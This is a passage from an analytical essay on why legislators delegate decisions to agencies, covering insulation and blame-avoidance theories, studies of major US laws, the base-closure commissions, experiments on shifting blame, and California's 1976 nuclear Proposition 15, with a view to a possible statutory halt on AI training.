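The argument so far assumes that the same legislators stay in charge. The political scientist Terry Moe pointed out that they usually don't. After the next election, an agency may be run by opponents of the coalition that created it. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo 2001) explains that Moe therefore thought legislators would build protections into the agency from the start. They might write its duties in great detail, staff it with professionals who guard their independence, limit political oversight, or give the courts a larger role.

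These protections also bind the coalition that creates them, because a rule that stops a hostile president from redirecting an agency also stops a friendly one from improving it. Moe thought such protections explained why so many agencies look badly designed.

Moe's argument can predict either more or less delegation. A coalition that fears defeat can write laws so detailed that the agency has almost no choices left, or it can give the agency wide powers and shield it from political control. It should avoid giving a vague mandate to an agency that the next president will control.

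Protections of this kind last because American laws are hard to repeal. Moe noted in *Power and Political Institutions* (2005) that it may take a strong coalition to create an agency but only a weak one to save it, since its supporters need to block a new law at only one of several stages. Those supporters need not be the people who created it. In a parliamentary system, where one party usually controls both the legislature and the executive, a new majority can simply change the law.

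De Figueiredo's model qualifies the argument. Two groups take turns in power, and each can wreck the other's programmes or leave them alone in the hope of similar treatment later. When either might win the next election, both have more reason to restrain themselves. When one group will probably lose, only that group has reason to protect its programmes. Moe's prediction should therefore hold best for a normally weak coalition that briefly holds power.

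Delegation can also protect legislators from their own later temptations. A government that promises low inflation has a reason to break the promise once workers and employers have agreed wages based on it, because cutting interest rates would then create jobs for a while. Workers can foresee this and ask for higher wages at the start, so the country gets the inflation without the jobs. Letting an independent central bank set interest rates makes the promise believable, which economists call a "credible commitment".

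De Figueiredo and Stiglitz apply the same reasoning to railways and communications networks. Once a company has built its network, a government is tempted to force its charges down until the investors lose their money. Investors who expect this will not build. An independent regulator can reassure them if politicians cannot tell it what to do.

That proviso distinguishes delegating to make a commitment from delegating to shift blame. The members of Congress who quietly pressed the Environmental Protection Agency to go slowly on lead kept some influence over a decision they had publicly given up. That influence helped them avoid blame, but it would ruin a commitment. Politicians may be glad that central bankers take the blame for high interest rates, but the commitment would be worth making even if voters blamed politicians for every rise.

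### What 257 major laws contain

Epstein and O'Halloran tested their theory on 257 important laws that Congress passed between 1947 and 1992. Most came from the political scientist David Mayhew's list of laws that newspapers treated as important at the time or that experts later judged important. For each law, they read the summary in *Congressional Quarterly* and counted the major provisions that gave the executive branch discretion.

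The share of such provisions is the "delegation ratio", *r*. Epstein and O'Halloran then looked for 14 kinds of constraint, such as spending limits, reporting duties, expiry dates and appeals. They measured total discretion as

discretion = *r* − (kinds of constraint present / 14) × *r*.

If 10 of a law's 40 provisions delegate authority, its delegation ratio is 0.25. If the law also contains 7 of the 14 kinds of constraint, its discretion score is half that ratio, or 0.125.

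The average law delegated in 28% of its provisions and had a discretion score of 0.18. Only nine laws scored above 0.5, and 25 delegated nothing. Delegation stayed fairly steady over the period while constraints grew, so discretion fell. This is hard to reconcile with the view that Congress hands over its difficult work and then ignores it.

The data also fit the predictions fairly well. When one party controlled the presidency and the other controlled at least one chamber of Congress, laws scored about 4 percentage points lower on discretion, where the average score was 18 percent. Congress gave agencies more discretion in laws from committees that held more hearings, which Epstein and O'Halloran used as a sign of a complex subject. It also gave agencies more discretion when the committee's majority-party members were further from the views of their party as a whole, apparently because the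 chamber trusted an agency more than such a committee.

But a count of provisions can miss how much each one matters. A clause that lets an agency set air quality standards for the whole country counts the same as one that lets it sign a contract. A law like the Clean Air Act of 1970 could contain many specific provisions and still leave the painful decisions to somebody else.

Epstein and O'Halloran argued that if Congress delegated merely to avoid hard choices, it would not write such detailed laws on tax, Social Security and the minimum wage. Their list of the 25 laws without delegation includes a minimum wage increase, several Social Security increases and the Tax Reduction Act of 1975. Fiorina would have expected Congress to write those laws itself and take the credit, so the list supports their argument less well than it first appears to.

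But the list also includes the Excess Profits Tax Act of 1950, a 1968 law adding an income tax surcharge, and the law that banned cigarette advertising on television. Congress itself imposed that ban on tobacco companies and broadcasters. So members sometimes voted openly to impose losses, even large ones. The advertising ban is the easiest of these for a blame theorist to explain, since the companies would have known whom to punish however Congress had written the law.

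The laws that gave the most discretion covered pollution, defence, health research and aid to homeless people. Epstein and O'Halloran explained that these areas have "only a political downside", because mistakes can be disastrous while good policy wins few votes. This sounds a lot like blame avoidance. The legislators in their theory also want to be re-elected, and a theory that counts every electoral risk as a drawback of making policy in Congress can explain much of the evidence that Weaver and Fiorina would cite for theirs.

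### Do legislators delegate when voters are watching?

Stéphane Lavertu, a political scientist at Ohio State University, found a more direct way to compare the two views. Voters can only blame a legislator for what they notice, so if legislators delegate to avoid blame, one might expect them to delegate most on the issues that voters follow. If they care about the policy, or want credit for it, they should keep more control over those issues.

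Lavertu (2013), in *Public Attention and Statutory Delegation of Executive-Branch Policymaking Discretion*, used Epstein and O'Halloran's coding of 247 significant laws from 1947 to 1992. He measured public attention with Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. Other researchers had sorted the answers and the laws into the same 19 topics. Lavertu then took the median share of answers that each topic received each year from 1947 to 2004.

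Eight topics, including farming, banking, transport and energy, had a median of zero because hardly anyone named them in a typical year. They accounted for 98 of the laws. The other 149 dealt with the 11 topics that people did name, such as the economy, defence, civil rights and social welfare.

On average, 36% of the provisions in the low-attention laws delegated authority, against 25% in the high-attention laws. *For fear of popular politics* (Lavertu 2015), the published version of the study, reported that by one calculation the high-attention laws had 48% fewer delegating provisions. The 2013 working paper instead reported that the low-attention laws had 48% more, which would mean the high-attention laws had only about a third fewer. Both versions found less delegation in the high-attention laws, but the true gap could be anywhere from a third to a half.

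Attention also predicted delegation better than the usual explanations. Once Lavertu controlled for attention, neither divided government nor the closeness of the House vote had a clear effect. This is also a problem for Epstein and O'Halloran, because Lavertu used their data and divided government was one of their main predictors.

The topics in each group varied a great deal:

| Topic | Public attention | Laws | Provisions that delegate |
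|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign trade | Low | 8 | 54% |
| Science, space and communications | Low | 6 | 42% |
| Banking and commerce | Low | 11 | 30% |
| Environment | High | 20 | 47% |
| Defence | High | 8 | 38% |
| Social welfare | High | 15 | 12% |
| The economy | High | 27 | 7% |

Leaving out the 27 laws on the economy, a topic that includes tax, raises the high-attention average to about 29% and shrinks the gap from 11 percentage points to 7. But when Lavertu left out both the economy and defence, a finer measure of a topic's usual attention predicted delegation even better.

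Nearly all of the effect came from differences between topics. How worried people were about a topic in the year of the law predicted little beyond what their usual level of worry did. So another possible explanation is that pensions and taxes mostly involve dividing up money, while trade and pollution require constant technical decisions. Lavertu acknowledged that his comparisons between topics did not account for the need for expertise.

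### How a blame theorist can answer Lavertu

The finding rules out the simplest version of the blame theory, in which legislators delegate whatever voters are angry about. A defender of the theory can first reply that voters may pay attention to an issue without blaming anyone for it. Voters pay attention to pensions and jobs partly because they want more of them, and a legislator who delivers a pension increase has no reason to let an agency take the credit.

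Delegation may also offer less protection on a topic that gets a lot of attention. If newspapers report every step an agency takes, voters can trace those steps back to Congress, and a legislator who delegates keeps most of the blame. Delegating would then work best on subjects people pay little attention to, which is where Lavertu found more of it. This explanation is consistent with Fiorina and Arnold, but it makes the theory less useful for prediction. High attention gives legislators more blame to escape but makes delegation a less effective way to escape it, so a blame theorist could have explained Lavertu's result or its opposite.

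The data also exclude laws that never passed. In Weaver's account, legislators prefer to keep politically dangerous questions off the agenda, so a list of enacted laws may omit the most dangerous ones.

Lavertu's further tests gave the blame theory more positive support. Within the high-attention topics, laws delegated more when public concern had been unusually high in the three years before they passed. The effect came from laws that had faced a close vote in the House, and the blame theory predicts vague language when voters care about a bill and legislators are fighting over it. Congress also delegated more on low-attention topics when public interest rose after the law passed, though that pattern weakened when Lavertu compared laws only with others on the same topic.

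The published article concluded that fear of future public attention leads legislators to delegate if they are divided enough, but that they usually aren't. In general, they delegate less when the public is watching. So blame avoidance may explain why Congress delegates in some of its fiercest fights, but not in most of its ordinary work.

Moe's theory suggests another reading, in which organised groups matter more than voters. Lavertu illustrated this with the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform that followed the 2008 crisis. One financial lobbyist estimated that the statute settled no more than a quarter of the details. A consumer lobbyist expected to lose the advantage of public outrage once the argument moved to the regulators, and the Consumer Bankers Association had early on stopped lobbying Congress to prepare for that stage.

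An industry may welcome delegation if it expects the public to lose interest. If it expects the attention to continue, it has less to gain from a second fight and may want everything settled in the statute. This fits the finding that laws on high-attention topics delegated less when attention stayed high afterwards. Lavertu called these explanations speculative, since the data measure how much attention followed a law but not what anyone expected when it passed.

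### Two explanations for the base closures

Weaver counted the American base closure commissions as a successful case of passing the buck. Epstein and O'Halloran cited base closures too, but as an example of a decision that legislatures handle badly and therefore sensibly delegate.

The United States had about 3,800 military bases in 1990, and most people who had studied the matter thought it needed fewer. Yet no major base closed between 1977 and 1991, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures* (2004). A 1977 law required the Defense Department to study the effects of each proposed closure and report to Congress, which made closing a base very difficult. Several attempts to relax the law failed.

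In October 1988 Congress tried using an independent commission to recommend base closures. That December the commission recommended closing 86 facilities and reorganising 59 others, for an estimated saving of $693.6 million a year, and Congress let the list stand. *Previous Base Closure Rounds* (1995) counts 16 of the closures as major and puts the total reduction at about 3% of the domestic base structure.

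A second law, passed in 1990, set up three more commissions, for 1991, 1993 and 1995. The Defense Department proposed closures, and the commission could add or remove bases before sending its list to the president, who could approve it or ask for changes. Once the president sent the list to Congress, the closures went ahead unless Congress rejected the whole list by joint resolution within 45 days. The four commissions from 1988 to 1995 recommended closing 98 major bases and hundreds of smaller ones.

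On the collective-action view, the commissions solved a problem that would exist even if voters knew exactly whom to blame. Suppose each of 100 districts has a base that the country no longer needs. Each base brings its district a benefit of 10 and costs taxpayers 20, or 0.2 per district. If only one base closes, its district loses 10 and saves 0.2. If every base closes, each district loses 10 and saves 20, for a net gain of 10. But each member would do better by keeping their own base while all the others close. If members can amend the list of closures, they will trade exemptions until nothing is left on it.

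An all-or-nothing vote prevents this. Roll Call's *Who Made Who* (2015) explains that Congress adopted it so that no state would gain from its influence or better lobbying. *BRAC History* adds that anyone who wanted to save one base had to accept the political consequences of defeating the whole package.

The order of events also helped. Suppose the commission in the same example will close 16 of the 100 bases. Before the list exists, each member faces a 16% chance of losing 10 and is certain to save 3.2, for an expected gain of 1.6. All 100 members therefore have a reason to create the commission. Once the list appears, 84 of them still have a reason to let it through, and they could openly defend doing so to their constituents.

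The blame theory better explains why Congress did not have to vote for the closures. If the only problem had been members trading exemptions, a simple yes-or-no vote on the package would have solved it, and the 84 would have voted yes. Because the list took effect by default, nobody had to vote to close bases. Members who lost a base could vote to reject the list, and when there was a recorded vote, the others only had to vote against rejecting it. That gave them some protection from blame, though an opponent could still describe it as a vote for the closures.

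Even this detail has another explanation. A joint resolution normally needs the president's signature, and the president had already approved the list, so a base's defenders would probably have needed two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto and save it. The default therefore also made it hard for Congress to back out, which helped members who sincerely wanted the savings.

The events of 1977 are harder for the blame theory to explain. For most of American history, presidents had opened and closed bases with little interference, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)* (2019). Members of Congress could have let the Pentagon close bases and then denounced it, but after large closures in the 1960s and 1970s they took much of that power away. Delegation gives legislators little protection when a loss is large, local and easy to see, presumably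 because voters who have lost their jobs care less about who ordered the closure than about whether their representative stopped it.

When Congress gave up the decision on base closures again in 1988, it turned to a commission rather than simply handing the decision back to the Pentagon, which had the expertise. Members feared that an administration would use closures to punish them. Representative Richard Armey complained that presidents of both parties had used the threat of a closure to win votes in Congress. In 1990 the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, proposed a new list of closures without a commission. The Democratic chairman of the House Armed Services Committee rejected it because too many of the bases were in Democratic districts, and said that only another commission could produce a fair list. Epstein and O'Halloran's theory explains this distrust well, whereas legislators looking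 only for somebody to blame should have been happy to let a Republican defence secretary decide.

Some members objected that Congress was abdicating its constitutional responsibilities, but Congress used the base-closure procedure for a fifth round in 2005. That round's commission found that the Pentagon had greatly overestimated the savings. The Defense Department asked for another round every year from 2013 to 2017, but Congress had not authorised one by 2019. The procedure still hid responsibility as well as it had before, so a wish to shift blame cannot have been enough for Congress to use it, and members also had to think the closures were worthwhile.

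### Where the predictions differ

The theories disagree most clearly about decisions that are simple but painful, such as whether to freeze pensions. Legislators don't need technical expertise to make that decision, so if Congress delegated it, fear of blame would be a better explanation than a lack of expertise. The expertise theory also predicts that legislators will delegate technical decisions that do little harm to anyone, such as how to organise research grants. Under the blame theory, they would have little reason to do so.

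The two views also differ on who should receive the power. Legislators who care about policy should delegate less to a president they oppose. Legislators who want a scapegoat have no such reason to hold back, and might even prefer an opponent. Epstein and O'Halloran found less discretion under divided government, but Lavertu found no clear effect in nearly the same laws, so this test is unresolved.

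Moe's theory in particular can be tested by looking at coalitions that expect to lose the next election. If the theory is right, such a coalition would insist on precise duties or an agency that its successors cannot easily redirect, even if this makes its own role more obvious to voters. A coalition worried mainly about blame would prefer a vague law, whatever its chances at the next election.

Legislators' behaviour after a law passes also helps to show why they delegated. Those who delegated to get a good policy should want to know when the agency departs from it, while those who delegated to avoid blame should avoid any control that voters can see. The growing number of constraints in the laws Epstein and O'Halloran studied suggests that legislators do want to know. Private pressure on an agency fits both theories, which is one reason the history of leaded petrol is hard to interpret.

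The blame theory, unlike the expertise theory, also depends on how voters react. If people harmed by an agency's rule blame their representative as much as they would have after an open vote, then β in the earlier payoff model is 1, and delegating doesn't protect the representative. Congress would still have a reason to delegate, because it would need somebody to write the other 2,800 rules.

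## Whether voters really blame the delegator less

Researchers can try to measure the share of blame that a legislator keeps after delegating (β in the payoff model above). They need to compare two groups of people who suffer the same loss, one where a decision-maker imposes it directly and one where the decision-maker lets someone else decide. If the second group blames the decision-maker less, delegation has removed some of the blame. Such a clean comparison is rarely possible with real legislatures, so most of the evidence comes from laboratory games and surveys.

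### Handing over an unfair choice

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) studied university students in Zurich. Each group of four divided 20 points, each worth about $2.40. Player A could choose a fair split that gave everyone 5 points, or an unfair one that gave 9 each to A and player B and 1 each to the two receivers. A could also hand the choice to B, who then had to decide.

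One receiver, picked at random, could then give up one point to take up to seven points away from the other players. Both receivers had to say in advance how they would punish in each possible case. The main version had 144 participants, half of them receivers.

When A chose the unfair split, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from A and 0.75 from B. When A delegated and B chose it, they took 1.31 from A and 3.96 from B. A therefore lost about 31% as much as when A chose the unfair split directly. Delegating shifted most of the punishment to B, but the total hardly changed, rising from 5.02 points to 5.27. Receivers punished almost nobody after a fair split.

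Bartling and Fischbacher also ran three variations. In the first, students played ten rounds with changing partners. In the second, A could delegate only to a die roll with a 40% chance of producing the unfair split. In the third, A could choose the fair split or delegate, but could not choose the unfair split directly.

| Version | Points A lost for choosing the unfair split | Points A lost if it followed delegation | Share A kept |
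|---|---|---|---|
| Delegating to B | 4.27 | 1.31 | 31% |
| Delegating to B, ten rounds | 3.43 | 0.86 | 25% |
| Delegating to a die | 4.64 | 2.98 | 64% |
| A can only be fair or delegate | – | 1.53 | – |

Receivers in the ten-round version punished A no more in later rounds than in earlier ones, so they did not learn to see through the tactic. The die still protected A, but less than a person did.

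Players seem to have anticipated this. Only 17% of those in A's position delegated when receivers could not punish anyone, compared with 56% when they could. In the main version, delegating earned A an average of 5.93 points, against 4.80 for the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. B had no more information, time or skill than A, so the game shows that fear of punishment alone can make people delegate, though not how much delegation in Congress has that cause.

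The seven-point limit may also exaggerate how much blame shifts. When A chose the unfair split, 29 of 71 receivers took all seven points from A. Receivers who punish that heavily can take points from B only by taking fewer from A, whereas a voter can be furious with both an agency and a legislator. But the limit cannot fully explain the shift. Bartling and Fischbacher describe an experiment by Coffman in which one player could either keep $10 directly or take it from an intermediary who would otherwise have had to share it with a recipient. An observer could punish only the player who made this choice, yet still punished less when the money came through the intermediary.

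### Delegates with no real choice

Bartling and Fischbacher suggested that observers hold people responsible according to how much each raised the chance of the bad outcome. Suppose receivers initially think the unfair split has a 40% chance, which rises to 70% once A delegates. If B then chooses it, the chance rises to 100%. A and B have each added 30 percentage points, so receivers should punish them equally. This measure predicted punishment across the different versions better than measures based on unequal payoffs or on the players' intentions.

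The idea implies that a safety standard would give legislators little protection from blame. If Congress requires proof that it knows no developer can supply, it has already made a halt almost certain, and the agency that rejects the applications makes it only slightly more likely. Voters who reasoned this way would leave nearly all the blame with Congress, and β would be close to 1.

But people don't seem to reason this way consistently. Oexl and Grossman (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, changed the game so that the intermediary could choose only between two unfair outcomes, which meant that delegating ruled out a fair one. Receivers still punished delegators less than players who chose an unfair outcome themselves, and delegators ended up with more money. Receivers also punished the intermediary more than when the first player chose directly.

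That extra punishment disappeared when the intermediary could only start a random draw between the two outcomes. An intermediary seems to attract blame only if it makes some choice, even one that makes no difference to the people who lose. An agency that holds hearings, weighs a developer's evidence and publishes reasons for refusing a certificate would appear to be choosing, even if the statute had made the refusal inevitable.

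In *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, Hill (2015) objected that none of these games measures blame directly. A receiver may take points from someone without thinking that person did anything wrong, and the researchers had not checked whether participants thought an unequal split was immoral. Hill instead wrote short stories about a legislature that delegates to an agency, and asked readers to rate how much blame each deserved. Readers blamed the legislature significantly less when it acted through an agency, even if the agency had no power to change the outcome.

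Hill's experiment comes closest to the question about Congress, and it supports the blame theory. But its readers were outside observers who had lost nothing. Someone who has lost a job may try harder to find out who delegated the decision.

Delegation can also protect a politician when there is a good reason to delegate. Fox and Jordan, in *Delegation and accountability*, modelled a legislator who can set policy directly or leave it to an expert agency, and identified conditions under which delegating gives the legislator some plausible deniability. If the agency knows more than the legislature, voters can't be sure that an unwelcome decision was the one their representative wanted.

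### Potholes and dirty streets

Surveys about public services have mostly found much smaller effects. James and colleagues showed 1,000 people in England photographs of badly damaged roads in an imaginary town. They gave each person one of four descriptions of who managed the repairs, then asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how much the town's politicians were to blame.

| What people learned about who managed repairs | Average blame of politicians |
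|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.4 |
| The politicians | 80.6 |
| A unit inside the local government | 76.4 |
| A private company under contract | 77.9 |

Politicians who delegated to a unit inside the local government got 4.2 points less blame than those who managed the work themselves (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 7.8), so they still got about 95% as much blame. The smaller reduction for hiring a private company could easily have been due to chance.

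People who learned nothing about the arrangements blamed politicians about as little as those who learned of the delegation. So politicians were blamed less when they had no visible connection with the roads, and pointing to a manager didn't reduce the blame further. Arnold's idea of traceability would predict this.

*A cross-cultural replication of "citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"* (Walker, James and colleagues, 2024) repeated the study with 3,600 people in the original Western setting, Hong Kong and South Korea. Unlike the original, it found that contracting to private firms reduced the blame of politicians, although such effects were typically weaker in East Asia. *Where Do Citizens Place Blame for Service Delivery Failure?* (Lee and Kim, 2024) surveyed more than 1,500 Americans and also found that people blamed public bodies less when a failed service had been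 run jointly with a private partner than when the government had run it alone. The original study may have found no effect partly because English politicians and contractors had been arguing publicly about who was responsible for failed services.

Politicians kept 95% of the blame for potholes, while students in Zurich kept 31% for an unfair split. One reason for the difference is that the students gave away the whole decision, and the politicians handed over only the daily management of the roads. James and colleagues told everyone that the politicians paid for the roads, and the blame score included questions about the repair budget and quality standards, which managers may not have controlled. A statute that lets an agency decide which AI models a company may train would transfer much more authority, so the politicians who passed it would probably keep less than 95% of the blame, at least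 among voters who hear nothing else about it.

### When people blame both

Most voters would hear something else about it. Abouharb, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Is the IMF a Scapegoat?*, tested the familiar excuse of blaming the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in Kenya, where the government was raising taxes and cutting fuel subsidies under an IMF loan programme. They recruited 1,946 Kenyans through Facebook and showed each of them one of three invented newspaper articles. The first described new economic reforms. The second added that the IMF had left the government little choice, and the third also included the opposition's reply that the government was responsible.

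Reading that the IMF had forced the reforms made people blame the IMF more, by 0.3 to 0.4 of a standard deviation. When they rated the IMF and President William Ruto separately, reading this had no measurable effect on how much they blamed Ruto. But when they had to pick one culprit, it made them about 12 percentage points less likely to pick him.

A researcher who asked only the second question would conclude that blame had shifted. The separate ratings are probably the better guide to an election. Agency heads are not on the ballot, so a voter who is angry with both the agency and the legislator can vote only against the legislator.

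The excuse did raise support for Ruto slightly, by 7% of a standard deviation, or 10% among people who paid enough attention to identify the invented article's name afterwards. When the article included the opposition's reply, the gain fell by almost half, and what remained could have been due to chance. This matters for Arnold's argument because an opponent who can easily remind voters who created the agency may undo most of what a legislator gains by delegating.

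Albrecht, Korac and colleagues (2025), in *Responsibility attribution, rewards, and sanctions for public service outcomes*, also found that people can blame more than one party. They used a 2018 survey of 2,277 people in Germany, some of whom read that satisfaction with a town's street cleaning had fallen from 95% to 80%. These people rated the cleaning department more responsible than the mayor (4.73 against 4.19 on a seven-point scale). But the more responsible they considered the department, the more they wanted the mayor held to account, even after the researchers controlled for how responsible they thought the mayor was. This may be partly because some people blame everybody. Still, if blaming one party generally reduced blame for the other, people who held the department more responsible should have wanted the mayor held to account less.

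An obvious attempt to shift blame can make things worse. In *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott had either a decision-maker or a spokesperson announce how money would be divided. When there was room to shift blame, people punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily for an unfair division if the spokesperson announced it. The researchers attributed this to how the spokespersons delivered the news. Miller and Reeves (2021) found that elected executives kept more public support in a crisis by accepting responsibility than by blaming others. A legislator who says "the agency did it" may therefore do worse than one who says nothing and lets people notice the agency's role.

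### Visible control over the agency

Blame can move to an agency, become diffuse, or stay with the politicians. Researchers cannot distinguish the first two outcomes by surveying people only about the politicians, because the politicians receive less blame in both cases. Heinkelmann-Wild, Zangl and colleagues (2021), in *Blame shifting and blame obfuscation*, tried to distinguish them by counting whom people blamed in media coverage of two European policies.

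During the debt crisis, European Union governments first rescued indebted eurozone members mainly through funds that governments controlled. From July 2012 the European Central Bank, which is independent of them, took a leading role, and governments then received a smaller share of the public blame. Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues' explanation is that a government can credibly deny controlling an independent bank, and the opposition finds it harder to claim otherwise.

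The other case was the control of Europe's sea borders. The EU's own border agency, Frontex, led the work from late 2014, but during 2017 governments came to rely on the Libyan coast guard, which they funded, equipped and trained. Public blame for the policy then became less frequent overall, because journalists and opposition parties watch foreign bodies less closely than their own government.

Both crises had also eased by the time the later arrangements began, which could easily explain why people complained less about the borders. The easing is a weaker explanation for why a smaller *share* of the complaints about the bailouts named governments. The evidence that blame moved to an independent body is therefore stronger than the evidence that it became diffuse.

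In the United States, control over an agency usually means control by the president. *Institutional Design and the Attribution of Presidential Control* (Ruder 2014) compared two agencies that enforced the same policy, one more insulated from the president than the other. News stories about the less insulated agency contained more political material linking it to the president. In an experiment, this material made readers more likely to think the president was in charge. *Agency Design, the Mass Media, and the Blame for Agency Scandals* (Ruder 2015) found that people held the president more responsible for an agency scandal when news coverage explained the president's formal powers over the agency.

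When Congress delegates to an ordinary executive agency, some of the blame may fall on the president instead of the agency. That would suit members of the opposing party very well, but it is less useful to members of the president's own party, because an unpopular president can cost them their seats. Delegating to an independent commission would protect the president better, but it would give the opposing party a less attractive target.

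Ruder also examined more than 150,000 newspaper articles and found that many agencies with significant regulatory powers received very little coverage. When hardly anyone reads about an agency's decisions, blame for them can become diffuse. An agency that had just stopped the world's most valuable AI companies from training new models would be very unlikely to escape coverage. Reporters would soon look up which law authorized the halt and who had voted for that law.

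Naming an official may help politicians. *Heuristics and political accountability in complex governance* describes experiments in which 1,105 American adults judged failures in small-business lending and farm inspections by two federal agencies. According to a summary by PoliSciData, *Administrators vs. Politicians*, people were less willing to vote for incumbents after a failure they could easily judge, but less so if they could identify an administrator who was responsible. This evidence is useful because people said how they would vote, whereas most of the other studies asked only about blame.

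These results suggest that blame is most likely to shift from politicians to another body when that body is named and independent, and makes the choice itself without their interference. Blame becomes diffuse when the body is obscure, private or foreign. It stays with politicians when they visibly control the body, or when an opponent keeps telling voters that they do. The legislators who pressed the Environmental Protection Agency to go slowly on lead did so quietly, as they would have to if they wanted to influence the agency and still be able to blame it.

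Delegation may also reduce the total amount of blame. *Legitimizing Agencies* reports experiments in which Americans read about how an agency had made a policy and rated the policy as more legitimate when politically insulated experts had made the decision. In the payoff model, this would lower *c*, the total blame for the policy, even if β stayed the same. It would also be an honest advantage, since voters would accept the decision because they trusted the people who made it.

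### Whether credit moves as well

Fiorina's theory also needs α, the share of credit the legislator keeps, to be larger than β. Far fewer experiments have studied credit.

In *Receiving credit*, Argenton, Potters and Yang ran the four-player game with rewards instead of punishments. Receivers rewarded a player more for making the fair choice than for delegating to someone who then made it. So politicians who delegate should expect to lose some credit as well as some blame, and α is below 1.

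*Private Contracting and Citizen Attitudes Toward Local Government* fits the theory less well. In its survey experiment, people were more likely to blame local government when a private contractor failed than to praise it when the contractor succeeded. Negativity bias, which the payoff model already includes in *c*, might explain this. But if delegation itself caused the difference, α would be smaller than β, and Fiorina's legislator would do better to act openly.

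The German survey's results are mixed. People held the mayor slightly more responsible when street cleaning improved (4.33) than when it got worse (4.19). But they were much less eager to reward the mayor (3.51) than to sanction the mayor (4.31). The mayor scored lower than the cleaning department on both, by slightly more on rewards than on sanctions. Albrecht and colleagues did not test a town where the mayor ran the service directly, so nobody can calculate α or β from their figures.

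All of these studies examined credit for results. None measured the credit a legislator can win on the day of the vote for taking a position, and that credit is probably the best reason to think α could be much larger than β.

### From a split of money to a halted industry

In both the Zurich game and a halt to AI, somebody deliberately imposes a loss on other people, who know what they have lost. In the road surveys, by contrast, nobody chooses to have potholes, and citizens may blame a politician for them because they suspect laziness or incompetence.

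But player A profited personally from the unfair split. Legislators who halted AI would say they were protecting the public from a catastrophe. Voters who believed them might not blame anyone, while those who thought the danger was imaginary might blame everyone involved. None of these experiments tested how people assign blame for a loss that politicians impose to prevent a larger one.

The people who lose from a halt would also differ from those in the experiments, who were mostly students or samples of ordinary citizens. The first to suffer would be AI companies, their employees and their investors. For the companies, β is probably close to 1, as Fiorina expected for any organised group. The lower estimates, if they apply at all, apply to ordinary voters who notice later that a product is missing or a pension fund has shrunk.

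A long delay before the agency's decision could reduce the blame legislators receive. The Zurich students learned within a single session who had delegated, while an agency might refuse the first certificate a year or more after Congress had voted. But a delay could also give an opponent time to run advertisements, which a laboratory session does not. Experiments such as the one in Kenya have tested the effect of an opponent's reply, but not the effect of a long delay.

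Delegation might also shift blame without changing any votes. Feinstein (2024) notes that Americans' opinions of the president are largely stable and follow party lines, and that people often interpret new information to fit what they already believe. If the same is true of Congress, many voters would support or oppose their representative whether or not an agency had given the order. Delegation would mainly affect the few who might switch, though they could decide a close race.

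Voters may also blame legislators for doing nothing. *Public Accountability beyond Institutional Control*, a 2025 study of 1,652 Swiss citizens, examined why people blame public institutions for crises that private companies cause. A legislature that kept the subject off its agenda and left AI companies alone could face the same reaction after a disaster.

The Zurich figure of about 0.3 is probably close to the lowest value β could have for a halt. In that experiment, Player A delegated the whole decision, the receivers could deduct only a limited number of points, and nobody reminded them that A had chosen to delegate. The English road survey gives about 0.95, and the separate ratings in Kenya suggest a value close to 1. For a halt that makes the news and divides the parties, a value near the upper end seems the better guess, though no experiment has measured β directly for such a case.

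The difference between those values determines whether delegation can make an unpopular policy worthwhile for a legislator. Suppose again that the policy would bring 10 units of credit if Congress enacted it openly, and that a legislator who delegates keeps 70% of the credit. If β is 0.31, delegating is worthwhile as long as the blame for acting openly would be below about 23. If β is 0.95, the limit falls to about 7, and acting openly would also be worthwhile at that level of blame. Even if the legislator kept all the credit, the limit would be only about 10.5, compared with 10 for acting openly.

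## What happened when safety standards halted a technology or product

The experiments measure how people assign blame after a decision. They can't show whether a legislature will pass a halt, or whether the halt will last once people feel its drawbacks. Some American laws give evidence on both questions. Since 1976 California has barred new nuclear power plants until the country can dispose of their waste. In 1977 a federal safety standard required officials to ban the sweetener saccharin, but Congress intervened before the ban took effect.

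### Proposition 15

In California, citizens who collect enough signatures can put a proposed law directly to the voters. On 8 June 1976 they voted on one such measure, Proposition 15, which set conditions for nuclear power. *Special Report*, a press article published before the vote, counted three operating nuclear plants that supplied 5% of the state's energy. Four more were under construction, and companies were planning another 24.

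One of Proposition 15's conditions was full compensation for victims of a nuclear accident. The federal Price-Anderson Act limited the industry's total liability for an accident to $560 million, so meeting the condition would have required Congress to repeal the limit or the operators to waive it.

The other condition, on safety, would have required the state legislature to find, by a two-thirds vote, that comprehensive tests in actual operation had shown the plants' safety systems to be effective, according to the legal article *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976). The legislature would also have had to find no reasonable chance that nuclear waste would escape and do harm, whether through an earthquake, theft, war or social instability.

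Failure to meet these conditions would have restricted plants already running. According to *Nuclear Power Plants*, the official ballot summary, if the liability limit had not been lifted within one year, existing plants could have run at no more than 60% of their licensed power, and nobody could have built new ones. After five years, existing plants would have had to cut their output by 10% annually unless the legislature had confirmed they were safe. *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* calculated that full implementation would have ended nuclear power in California by June 1987.

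Supporters said the measure merely required sensible safeguards. Opponents said it was a thinly disguised moratorium, and called it the "Shutdown Initiative".

The opponents were probably right about its effect. Congress had voted overwhelmingly to extend the Price-Anderson Act six months earlier, and a company could not guarantee full compensation just by waiving the Act's protection. So California's plants would almost certainly have failed the first condition within a year, however safe they were. Under the second condition, little more than a third of legislators could have blocked a finding of safety.

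Supporters still had a serious argument for letting legislators decide. Nuclear experts disagreed sharply (Nobel laureates signed the official ballot arguments on both sides), and supporters thought elected officials should decide how much risk the public had to bear. They also asked why the industry needed a limit on its liability if accidents were so unlikely.

In one respect, Proposition 15 was the opposite of delegation. It would have made state legislators decide, in a recorded vote, a question that federal regulators were already handling. Legislators could have expected blame for any later accident if they voted to certify the plants, and for higher electricity bills if they refused.

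Utilities and nuclear manufacturers had $7 million to campaign against the measure, while its supporters had about $1 million. During the campaign, the California Supreme Court struck down the state's limits on campaign spending as a restriction on free speech. The measure lost by 4,048,355 votes to 1,950,430, or 67.5% to 32.5%.

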